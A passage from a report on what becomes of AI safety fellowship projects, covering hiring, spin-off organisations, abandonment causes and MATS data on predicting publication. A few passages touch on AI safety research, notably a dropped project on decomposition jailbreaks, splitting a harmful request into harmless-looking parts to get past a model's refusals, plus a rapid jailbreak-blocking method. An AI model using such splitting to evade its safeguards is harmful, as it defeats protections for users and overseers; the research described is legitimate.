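The survey's employment figures are harder to use. They count all four respondents from the fifth cohort's extension as working at both an AI safety organisation and a frontier lab, which could be true of someone on a lab's safety team. But the figures would mean that four of the 36 fellows were at frontier labs by late 2025, whereas the follow-up of 18 fellows had found only one. In its comments on the table, MATS puts the share of respondents at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, while every row of the table has at least 83%.

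### Hired by the host

A project can readily continue if the organisation that hosted the fellow hires them, because the mentor, colleagues and research priorities stay the same. Anthropic has run a fellowship like this since early 2025. Its researchers pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. Fellows now work for four months, mostly with openly available models and tools, and aim for a public output such as a paper.

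When Anthropic announced the programme in December 2024, it wanted every fellow to produce a paper. The first cohort had 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic has since published three sets of results in its calls for applicants.

| Fellows covered | Papers or publications | Hired by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort | over 80% produced papers | over 40% joined full-time |
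| "Previous cohorts", early 2026 | over 80% produced papers | over 40% received a full-time offer |
| More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | over 65% published | over 35% joined full-time |

Anthropic reported the same percentages as hires in a call for its May and July 2026 cohorts and as offers in a job posting for those cohorts. The two claims differ because a fellow can turn down an offer. If the first cohort had 10 to 15 people, its 40% was only about four to six fellows.

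The third set of figures, which Anthropic published in its call for a January cohort, is the most useful because it covers far more people. If the 35% applies to all 200 fellows, Anthropic has hired about 70. The number may be lower because the percentage is for "past cohorts" and some of the 200 may still be in the programme. Recent fellows have had little time to publish, which could explain why the publication rate fell from 80% to 65%.

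Anthropic counts the fellows who published work "from their fellowship", not the number of projects that led to publications. This is still a better measure of what happened to the projects than the MATS publication tracker, which includes papers on any topic.

Anthropic's hiring rate is far above the rate MATS found for its spring 2024 fellows. This isn't surprising, because Anthropic's fellowship is also a long job trial. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time role and tells them that strong performance may show they would be a good fit.

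A company decides separately whether to hire a fellow and whether to adopt their project. A mentor who has supervised the work for months can continue it without the fellow. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The method blocks a whole class of jailbreaks after only a handful of examples, and it became a key part of the protections Anthropic uses under ASL-3, a stricter level in its safety policy. Anthropic continued this project, but it doesn't say in its account whether it hired the fellow.

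Conversely, Anthropic may hire a fellow for a team that works on something else. The fellow then counts towards the 35%, but the project stops.

### Turning an idea into a doctorate

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, two respondents described continuing their research in academia. One had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the third cohort's extension into a doctoral project. The other, a first-year graduate student at Oxford, was continuing research begun at MATS.

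These are among the few cases where alumni explicitly say they took the work with them. Both respondents are anonymous, so readers can't check whether either idea ended up in a thesis. The Imperial student was only "trying" to turn the idea into a project, and a supervisor could still have said no.

A doctorate can suit an unfinished project, since it lasts for years and the student has some say in the topic. This applies more to new students, because those returning to a doctorate will usually have a topic already. One alumnus reported that taking time away for something unrelated to their doctorate had slightly damaged the relationship with their supervisor. MATS doesn't say which of the four students from the spring 2024 extension were new and which were returning, so the 22% can't be treated as the share who took a project into academia.

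Doctorates can also be interrupted. Another respondent was about to pause theirs to join an Anthropic team that studies model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If this person had continued a MATS project in the doctorate, the job would have been a second point at which the project could stop.

### Organisations that alumni founded

In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Another version of the announcement limits this to alumni who graduated before 2025 and startups that are still active (MATS). In both versions the figure is a share of alumni, several of whom may have co-founded the same startup.

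The figure also doesn't show what the founders took with them from the programme. Apollo Research, Timaeus and Decode Research, which a fellow from the spring 2024 extension co-founded, are each linked to MATS in a different way.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, launched in May 2023 (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing Apollo Research*). One alumnus told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. A donor who had mentored co-founder Marius Hobbhahn commented on Apollo's funding appeal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that Apollo's agenda was close to the one they would have designed for a new organisation.

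When Apollo Research launched, it planned to continue an existing approach to superposition, in which a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons. At least one founder therefore seems to have brought earlier research to the organisation, though it is unclear whether any of it began at MATS.

Bushnaq's modularity work, which began at AI Safety Camp, is the best-documented link between Apollo and a fellowship project. Bushnaq co-signed Apollo's launch post. MATS can fairly claim to have helped Apollo's founders, but Bushnaq's is the only fellowship project known to have moved there.

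#### Timaeus

Timaeus works on singular learning theory and uses it to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. MATS lists Timaeus and Apollo among the outcomes that alumni attribute to the programme. Timaeus's executive director, Jesse Hoogland, was in the third MATS cohort and its extension, where Evan Hubinger mentored him.

Hubinger was one of the main donors behind the $142,000 grant that funded Timaeus's launch, and he became an adviser. Ryan Kidd, a member of the MATS team, also donated. But Timaeus credits its research agenda to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, so MATS contributed mainly Hoogland's training and contacts.

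An alumnus told MATS that two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment would probably not have happened without the programme. Timaeus organised a conference on the same topic in Berkeley in the summer of 2023. If the alumnus was a founder of Timaeus, MATS helped build interest in the theory, although the ideas came from elsewhere.

#### Decode Research

SAELens, a code library for training sparse autoencoders, is the strongest case of a project that moved into a new organisation. Decode Research, whose co-founder Bloom was in the fifth MATS cohort, hosts it on GitHub (Decode Research). An old copy of the library, in the GitHub account hijohnnylin, is called "mats_sae_training", which strongly suggests that Bloom wrote the code, or an early version of it, for his work at MATS.

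Neuronpedia, the organisation's other main tool, began outside MATS. Johnny Lin created it in the summer of 2023 as a website for exploring the insides of language models, with a game in which players wrote explanations of what individual neurons do. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and rebuilt the site for researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which he called a significant change (Neuronpedia, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*). He credits Bloom with the new direction (Lin (2025), *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). A year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund allowed him to work on the site full-time, with Bloom's support (Neuronpedia).

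Bloom brought code and a research direction from his fellowship to a platform that someone else had already started. He has since left to run a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Neuronpedia has continued without him and was still announcing new features in July 2026. His work continued after he changed jobs because other people were using the tools and Lin was there to maintain them. Fellows who take a job with a half-finished experiment on a laptop rarely have that support.

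### A second fellowship

Some fellows go on to another programme and take their subject with them, as Bernardi did when he moved from GovAI to IAPS.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay tried to measure how common such moves are by going through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships. He chose programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job: MATS, GovAI, IAPS, PIBBSS, Apart's fellowship, ERA, Pivotal, Talos and Tarbell. ERA and Pivotal are mainly research programmes, while Talos and Tarbell concentrate on placing people in jobs.

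| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 25.4% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% | 21.2% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% |
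| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |

Overall, 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards. About 30% of ERA and Talos alumni did another fellowship either before or after, but only about 20% did one afterwards.

The true share of people who move on to another fellowship is probably higher than 11.1%. Clay included current participants, who can't have done a later fellowship yet. He also relied on LinkedIn profiles, and he notes that people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes there.

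The figures for individual programmes are less reliable. Clay found nine links between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four of the 12 IAPS alumni had done any other fellowship. He may have listed most people under a single programme. If so, the rates depend partly on which one he chose.

Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to do a second programme at a similar level. A commenter disagreed, saying that a fellowship combines mentoring with money for changing career, and that some people need six months of it instead of three. A fellow who continues the same project in a second fellowship gets something like an extension with a new mentor, while one who changes topic may spend weeks learning a new subject, as Dovetail's fellows did. Clay's data don't separate fellows who continued their projects from those who changed topic.

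Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety, which agrees with the figure MATS gives for its own alumni. When commenters were surprised that it was so high, Clay replied that he had made the estimate quickly, without a formal definition, and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He treats it as only a rough indication, and he too would be surprised if every programme kept as many people in the field as MATS.

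Another commenter asked how many alumni work at frontier labs and in which roles, since a job that speeds up AI development might do more harm than good. Clay estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. The commenter added that none of this shows what the alumni would have done without a fellowship. Clay had listed that as the most valuable question his data might help answer, but he did not yet know how to approach it.

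### Whether the project went too

None of these datasets records whether a fellow's project continued after they were hired. MATS asks its alumni about employers, funding and publications. Clay recorded fellowships and judged whether people worked in AI safety, and Anthropic counts hires.

Publication records could help identify projects that continued in new jobs. Authors usually list their current employer on a paper, so a paper on a fellowship project that names the fellow's new employer would be good evidence that the work continued there. Someone could check a whole cohort by listing its projects and searching for each fellow's later papers. If there were no later paper, the search couldn't distinguish a project the fellow dropped from one that continued privately at a new employer, so someone would have to ask the fellow.

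## Why projects are left unfinished, and what is lost when they are

Programmes keep much better records of what their fellows publish than of why some publish nothing. The evidence on causes comes from MATS's retrospectives, a few researchers who have written about work they dropped, and other fields where people start more short projects than they finish.

### How often projects stop in other fields

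Many scientists present results at a conference and never publish them in full. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (Scherer, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2018) combined 425 studies that followed 307,028 abstracts, mostly biomedical, and found that only 37.3% became full publications. It estimated that 46.4% are published in full within ten years of the conference, and 68.7% for randomised and other controlled trials.

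A conference abstract is reasonably comparable to a poster at a fellowship's closing symposium, since both describe work that is not yet a paper. Fellowships should find it easier to reach a given publication rate, because a fellow can post a preprint without waiting for a reviewer, while Scherer and colleagues mostly looked for journal articles. Even so, a programme that turned half its closing posters into papers would be doing about as well as these conferences do in ten years.

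Student research is closer to a fellowship in length and in the researchers' experience. *Seeds of Scholarship* (Krungkraipetch, Krungkraipetch et al., 2026) reviewed research programmes for medical students and found publication rates between 15% and 55%. *Excited When They See Their Name in Print* reports that the share of students who published at an Australian medical school where research is compulsory rose from 28% in the 2007 cohort to 50.2% in the 2015 cohort. Students who could negotiate their own project were more likely to publish.

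Both of those sources count students, while *Undergraduate Medical Education Research in Malaysia* counts projects. It reports that 257 compulsory projects led to 57 journal articles (22%). The 141 projects from the first three years produced 47 articles (33%), and the 116 from the last two years produced 10 (9%). The newest projects had had the least time to publish, as had the newest MATS cohorts.

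Experienced researchers with funding publish more often. At a German university medical centre, 65% of 363 projects funded by the centre led to at least one peer-reviewed paper (*Publication rates of research projects of an internal funding program*). About a third produced none, even though a committee had approved every project.

| Setting | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical conference abstracts | Abstracts published in full | 37% (46% by ten years) |
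| Medical student research, several countries | Students who published | 15–55% |
| Compulsory student research, Malaysia | Articles per project | 22% |
| Internally funded research, Germany | Projects with a peer-reviewed paper | 65% |
| Hackathons, 2018 | Projects still active after five months | 4% |
| US hackathons, 2018–19 | Projects still active after six months | 7% |

Most hackathon teams stop working on their projects soon after the event. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, followed the public code of 592 projects from 73 events. About 35% had at least one change to the code after the event, but only 17% were still active by the sixth day. The larger study in the last row, of 11,889 projects, comes from a research summary by It Will Never Work in Theory, *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021). These rates are a fair comparison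 only for Apart Research's weekend events. They also measure activity, so a small tool that is finished and needs no changes may count as inactive.

### What stops a project

#### Too little time

The spring 2024 fellows said they had barely built momentum after ten weeks. But they had chosen to stay on, and people who stay on are the most likely to have felt short of time.

Choosing a project takes up some of the main phase. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, three fellows from an early MATS cohort describe spending their first week on it. They settled on a goal that would be ambitious for a doctorate, a general method for turning intuitive concepts such as roundness into exact definitions, and hoped that it would also work for concepts like optimisation.

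Publishing adds further delay. Articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, spend about 100 days in review on average, according to *Students as ecologists*, a guide to mentoring undergraduates. That is longer than a 12-week main phase. Krungkraipetch and colleagues note that papers from one medical student programme often came out one to three years after it ended.

Even with four extra months, about a quarter of the spring 2024 fellows published nothing in any form.

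#### Mentors who withdraw

Mentors see fellows less often after the main phase, and some leave altogether. MATS reports that three mentor streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 cohort, but does not say how many fellows they had. Any stream that dropped out before the cohort started had no projects to leave unfinished.

The best figures on mentoring come from medical schools. In the review by Krungkraipetch and colleagues, programmes that guaranteed a continuing supervisor, protected research time and helped with writing had publication rates of 40–55%, compared with 15–25% for loosely organised programmes. Supervision can't explain the whole difference, because the better programmes also had more money and staff. The review is also small, and it gives the number of studies as ten in some places and eleven in others.

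*Students as ecologists* cites earlier research in which biomedical students also published more when they had worked with their mentor for over a year. But a pair whose project is going well has more reason to stay together, so a long partnership may be partly a result of success.

After the 2024 extension, MATS found that some alumni had collaborators, a research direction and funding, while others lacked these and typically felt stuck. Losing a mentor probably matters most to the alumni who felt stuck, because they have nobody else to work with.

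#### Money

Over 60% of the winter 2023–24 fellows told MATS at the end of the programme that their publication record was an obstacle to their career. A weak record can make it harder to get funding, because funders like to see papers, but a fellow may need funding to finish a paper.

Living cheaply doesn't solve this, because experiments on language models cost money too. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a MATS fellow recalls assuming they could have paid for their experiments from a salary if they hadn't got into MATS. The fellow now thinks this would have been largely impossible.

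There is fairly good evidence that a lack of money stopped experimental projects before MATS arranged funding for its extension. The evidence is weaker for theory projects, which need little computing. Today, a lack of money mainly affects people who leave without an extension and volunteer teams whose members have no stipend.

#### Scattered teams

There is little evidence that remote teams finish fewer projects, though they seem likely to lose touch. MATS knows which of its 2024 extension fellows worked remotely and could compare their publications with those of the London group, but it has not published that comparison.

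Nolte and colleagues studied what keeps hackathon teams going, but only at in-person events. Neither team size nor having worked together at earlier hackathons predicted whether a project continued in the first six days. Over the following months, projects lasted longer when the team had a wider mix of skills and when those skills suited the project.

About 54% of teams wrote that they intended to continue, but fewer than 4% of projects were still active after five months. Among the teams with plans, 73% wanted to add features and only 12% wanted to finish what they had set out to build.

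#### A new job or degree

People who start a job or return to a degree have less time for an old project. Krungkraipetch and colleagues cite a survey of medical students in Nepal in which 78% named the demands of their curriculum as a barrier to research, 72% named funding and 62% named lack of time. SPAR mentees face similar demands when exams begin.

Nobody has counted how many fellowship projects end this way. The opposite can also happen, as when Bushnaq continued his AI Safety Camp research at Apollo Research.

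#### Weak or null results

Null results, in which an experiment finds no effect, are the best-measured cause on the list, though the measurements come from medicine. Scherer and colleagues found that abstracts reporting any statistically significant result were 1.31 times as likely to reach full publication as the others. If 40% of abstracts without such a result were published, about 52% of those with one would be.

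First-person accounts from AI safety describe the same thing, usually mixed with other causes. In *Decomposition Jailbreak*, a researcher explains why they dropped several projects. The first, with the organisation Palisade Research, tested whether an attacker can get round a model's refusals by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The results were hard to measure, each finding raised more questions, and other researchers published similar work in the meantime. The researcher put a second project aside for other priorities after posting a quick demonstration on Twitter. The third was an attempt to predict OpenAI's releases from how often its outside testers posted on social media. The data covered about 30 accounts, the signal was weak, and the researcher had no free time for the project.

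Another researcher spent part of 2025 on independent projects while on sabbatical. Some led to useful output, and *My failed AI safety research projects Q1 Q2 2025* describes the rest as having "failed fast". None of these dropped projects came from a fellowship.

The sabbatical researcher later joined MATS, where they built a test setting for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. *My minor AI safety research projects Q3 2025* reports that they were not yet ready to write about it because Redwood Research, their collaborator, has a high bar for publication. A project can therefore have results and still look unfinished to outsiders.

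#### Coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, should have eased some of these problems in 2025 and 2026 by letting fellows run more experiments in ten weeks. No fellowship appears to have published data on whether projects now finish sooner. Even a clear rise in MATS publications could be due to either coding agents or extensions, which became longer over the same period.

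To test the idea, a programme would need the date of each project's first full draft, from cohorts before and after its fellows began to rely on agents. Faster coding doesn't bring back a mentor or shorten peer review. It could leave more projects unfinished if fellows use the time they save to start new ones.

### Whether anyone can predict completion

A programme that knew in week six which projects would succeed could give them the most time and money. MATS has looked at whether reviewers' scores for research plans or the information in fellows' applications can predict success.

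#### Research plan scores

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for the plans) uses rank correlation to compare the quality of fellows' plans with how well the fellows did afterwards. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. A value of +1 means that the fellows rank in the same order on both, 0 means that the orderings are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

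Suppose five fellows come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th for their plans, and 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th for the number of papers they later publish. The usual formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a fellow's two ranks and n is the number of fellows. Four fellows have a difference of 1 and one has a difference of 0, so the squares add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which is high. (When fellows tie, as they do if the outcome is simply whether they published, each gets the average of the tied ranks and the calculation changes slightly.)

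The real values are close to zero.

| Cohort | Fellows | Plan score and whether the fellow published | Plan score and mentor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 76 | +0.08 | +0.23 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 100 | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 87 | +0.04 | +0.06 |

With groups of this size, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. Averaged over the three cohorts, the correlation between plan scores and publication is about +0.03, with a rough 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.15, so a strong link is very unlikely. Even the highest of the three values, +0.08, would be a small effect. In a cohort where 70% of fellows publish, it would mean that about 74% of those in the top half for plan scores publish, compared with 66% of those in the bottom half.

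The eighth cohort gives the strongest reason to doubt that the plan mattered, because MATS had said that reviews of it would help decide who got an extension. Extended fellows published more often than the others, so if the plan scores had determined who got an extension, they should correlate with publication even if reviewers could not tell which projects were promising. They do not correlate, so the mentor's endorsement probably decided most extensions.

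The correlations may be low for several reasons. Reviewers mark a plan partly on its threat model and theory of change, neither of which helps much in getting a paper finished. Some fellows also change direction after handing in the plan. The publication data are also limited, since the ninth cohort had barely had time to publish and papers on other topics count.

MATS describes the correlations with publication as modest but generally positive, which is generous. Its recommendation is more cautious: keep the plan because writing one makes fellows think their project through, but use mentors' ratings to judge how well a fellow did.

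A halo effect may also distort mentors' ratings. A mentor who is impressed overall may tend to give high marks for everything. MATS suspects this because mentors score fellows on four separate qualities, but a single factor explains 60–70% of the variation in the scores. The analysis of plan scores also does not test whether mentors' ratings predict publication.

#### Application features

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a different statistic, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen fellow who published than to a randomly chosen fellow who didn't. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

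The models use each fellow's result on a standard coding test, their level of education and the number of skills they claimed at each of three levels. For the eighth and ninth cohorts they also use reviewers' scores of the application. The AUCs are 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75 for the sixth to ninth cohorts. In the eighth, 10 of 21 fellows had published, giving 110 pairs of one published and one unpublished fellow. The model ranked the published fellow higher in about 85 of them.

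That looks much better than the plan scores, but the figures are in-sample, meaning MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it. With only 21 fellows, a model with several features can fit chance patterns. By a rough calculation, a model given five random numbers per fellow would reach an in-sample AUC of about 0.75 in a group like the eighth cohort's. MATS warns that its AUCs are probably too optimistic, and the 95% interval for that cohort runs from 0.56 to 0.97.

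The models also seem to cover fewer people than MATS's description of roughly 50 to 80 fellows per sample, because its results table lists 42, 26, 21 and 87. The first three figures are within one of the number of fellows in those cohorts who did not get an extension. If the samples contain only those fellows, the models for these cohorts leave out the fellows who had the most time to publish. The plan scores cover nearly everyone, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

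Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record do seem useful. They made the largest contribution in the eighth and ninth cohorts, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists them as the clearest signal to keep. Krungkraipetch and colleagues found the same pattern in a long-running study of medical students, where those who published before graduating were 1.9 times as likely to publish afterwards. A publication record predicts which people will publish, but it gives little indication of which of their projects will work. A fellowship that relied on it heavily would also admit fewer newcomers, the people it exists to train.

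It was no easier to predict which hackathon projects would continue. Nolte and colleagues tested a model of short-term continuation on 99 projects, and it classified 76% of them correctly. Guessing that every project would stop would have been correct for 75%, because 74 of them did stop. The model identified only 5 of the 25 that continued.

A better test for MATS would build a model on one cohort, apply it to the next, and track projects instead of people. Until someone runs such a test, there is no good evidence that anyone can tell halfway through the programme which projects will be completed.

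### Whether it matters

Some people in the field think unfinished projects are a minor problem because the projects exist to train and test researchers. A former participant commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* thought the camp's projects were of lower quality than those at MATS and its participants more junior, and so saw it as closer to an early educational programme. A reader of the sabbatical researcher's notes thought the projects described there were mainly valuable for improving general machine learning skills.

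Stopping a weak project can be the right decision. Three more months in the MATS extension cost up to about $47,000 in stipend and computing at 2026 rates, and the fellow could spend that time on a better idea. In a comment on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a member of the MATS team thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows in a cohort account for most of its impact. If that's true, finishing an average project adds very little.

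Leaving projects unfinished does little harm only if the weak ones are the ones that stop. But a good project can stop as easily as a bad one when a mentor gets busy, a grant doesn't arrive or a fellow starts a doctorate. At the 10th AI Safety Camp, the team whose methods beat the standard approach in both test settings listed only a short talk as its output. Stopping also hurts the fellows, since many of them see a thin publication record as an obstacle.

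*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises the concern that AI safety will develop the bias of other fields, where researchers write up only the experiments that work. People would then waste time on ideas that others have already tried and dropped.

In the spring 2024 extension at MATS, some new fellows were extending an earlier fellow's research, but did not know it at first and were not in touch with that person. MATS estimated that an early introduction could have saved them several weeks of the four-month extension.

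This case gives the worry only limited support, because MATS does not say that the earlier project was unfinished or had a null result, and the earlier fellow may well have published it. The new fellows had not talked to anyone who knew the work, and a paper might not have given them practical details such as which settings had failed.

There is also a reasonable case against rescuing every null result. A beginner's failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, or the model was too small for the effect to show, and readers can't always tell which. Unpublished null results are dangerous in medicine because doctors choose treatments by combining published trials, and missing trials make the treatments look better than they are. Most fellowship projects don't feed into decisions like these. In AI safety, the likely harm is duplicated effort, and nobody has measured how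 much of it there is.

The training argument is a convincing reason not to turn every project into a paper, but it doesn't justify leaving no record. A fellow who stops a project can still spend an afternoon writing down what happened, so the loss that MATS describes could have been prevented with little effort.

### What programmes could do

Milestones tied to conference deadlines, which MATS considered after the 2024 extension, would restore some of the structure that fellows lose when the main phase ends. LASR Labs' record suggests that a fixed paper deadline can work for experimental projects, but it would help theory and governance projects less. Reviewers may also have little interest in a null result, even if it is submitted on time. In the hackathon data, intense activity just after the event was associated with a lower chance of long-term continuation, which hints that fellows who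 sprint to a deadline may be less willing to continue the project afterwards.

Hand-over records would most directly address the problem MATS described. MATS thought introductions were feasible when the same research manager oversees the old and new projects, but difficult across whole cohorts. It considered a more detailed system for tracking past and current projects, and expected mentors to point out related work. The difficulty has since grown because MATS now runs three cohorts a year.

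A short record could give the question, what the fellow tried, where the code is, why the work stopped and whom to ask. If each of 120 fellows took two hours to write one, the cohort would spend 240 hours, or six full-time weeks. The records would make up for that time if they saved two fellows three weeks each. Research managers already follow most projects closely enough to write a first draft. A private record would suit projects like the one with Redwood Research, where a partner doesn't want early results made public.

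Short public notes reach people outside the programme, and a few researchers already write them. *Research reality graphing to support AI policy and more* summarises part of the thinking behind an abandoned tool for mapping AI policy research, so that others can use it. Such notes take little effort to write, but they have to be usable. One reader of the sabbatical researcher's notes couldn't open the code for a project because it was in a private repository. Embarrassment may be a bigger barrier than effort. After complaints about calling null or inconclusive results "failed", the same researcher changed the word to "minor" in the next set of notes.

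More elaborate systems exist mainly as proposals. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* suggests a live database of research questions with the progress on each, and mentions that the map on AISafety.com already keeps a "graveyard" of discontinued projects. If someone kept it up to date, the database would help new fellows check whether anyone had tried an idea.

Under the pre-registration proposal, researchers would submit their plan before running the experiment, ideally to a journal that guarantees to publish the result whatever it is. That would remove the penalty for a null result, but it requires a fixed plan. Many fellows change their question in the first few weeks, so pre-registration would suit an extension, when they know exactly what to test, better than the main phase.
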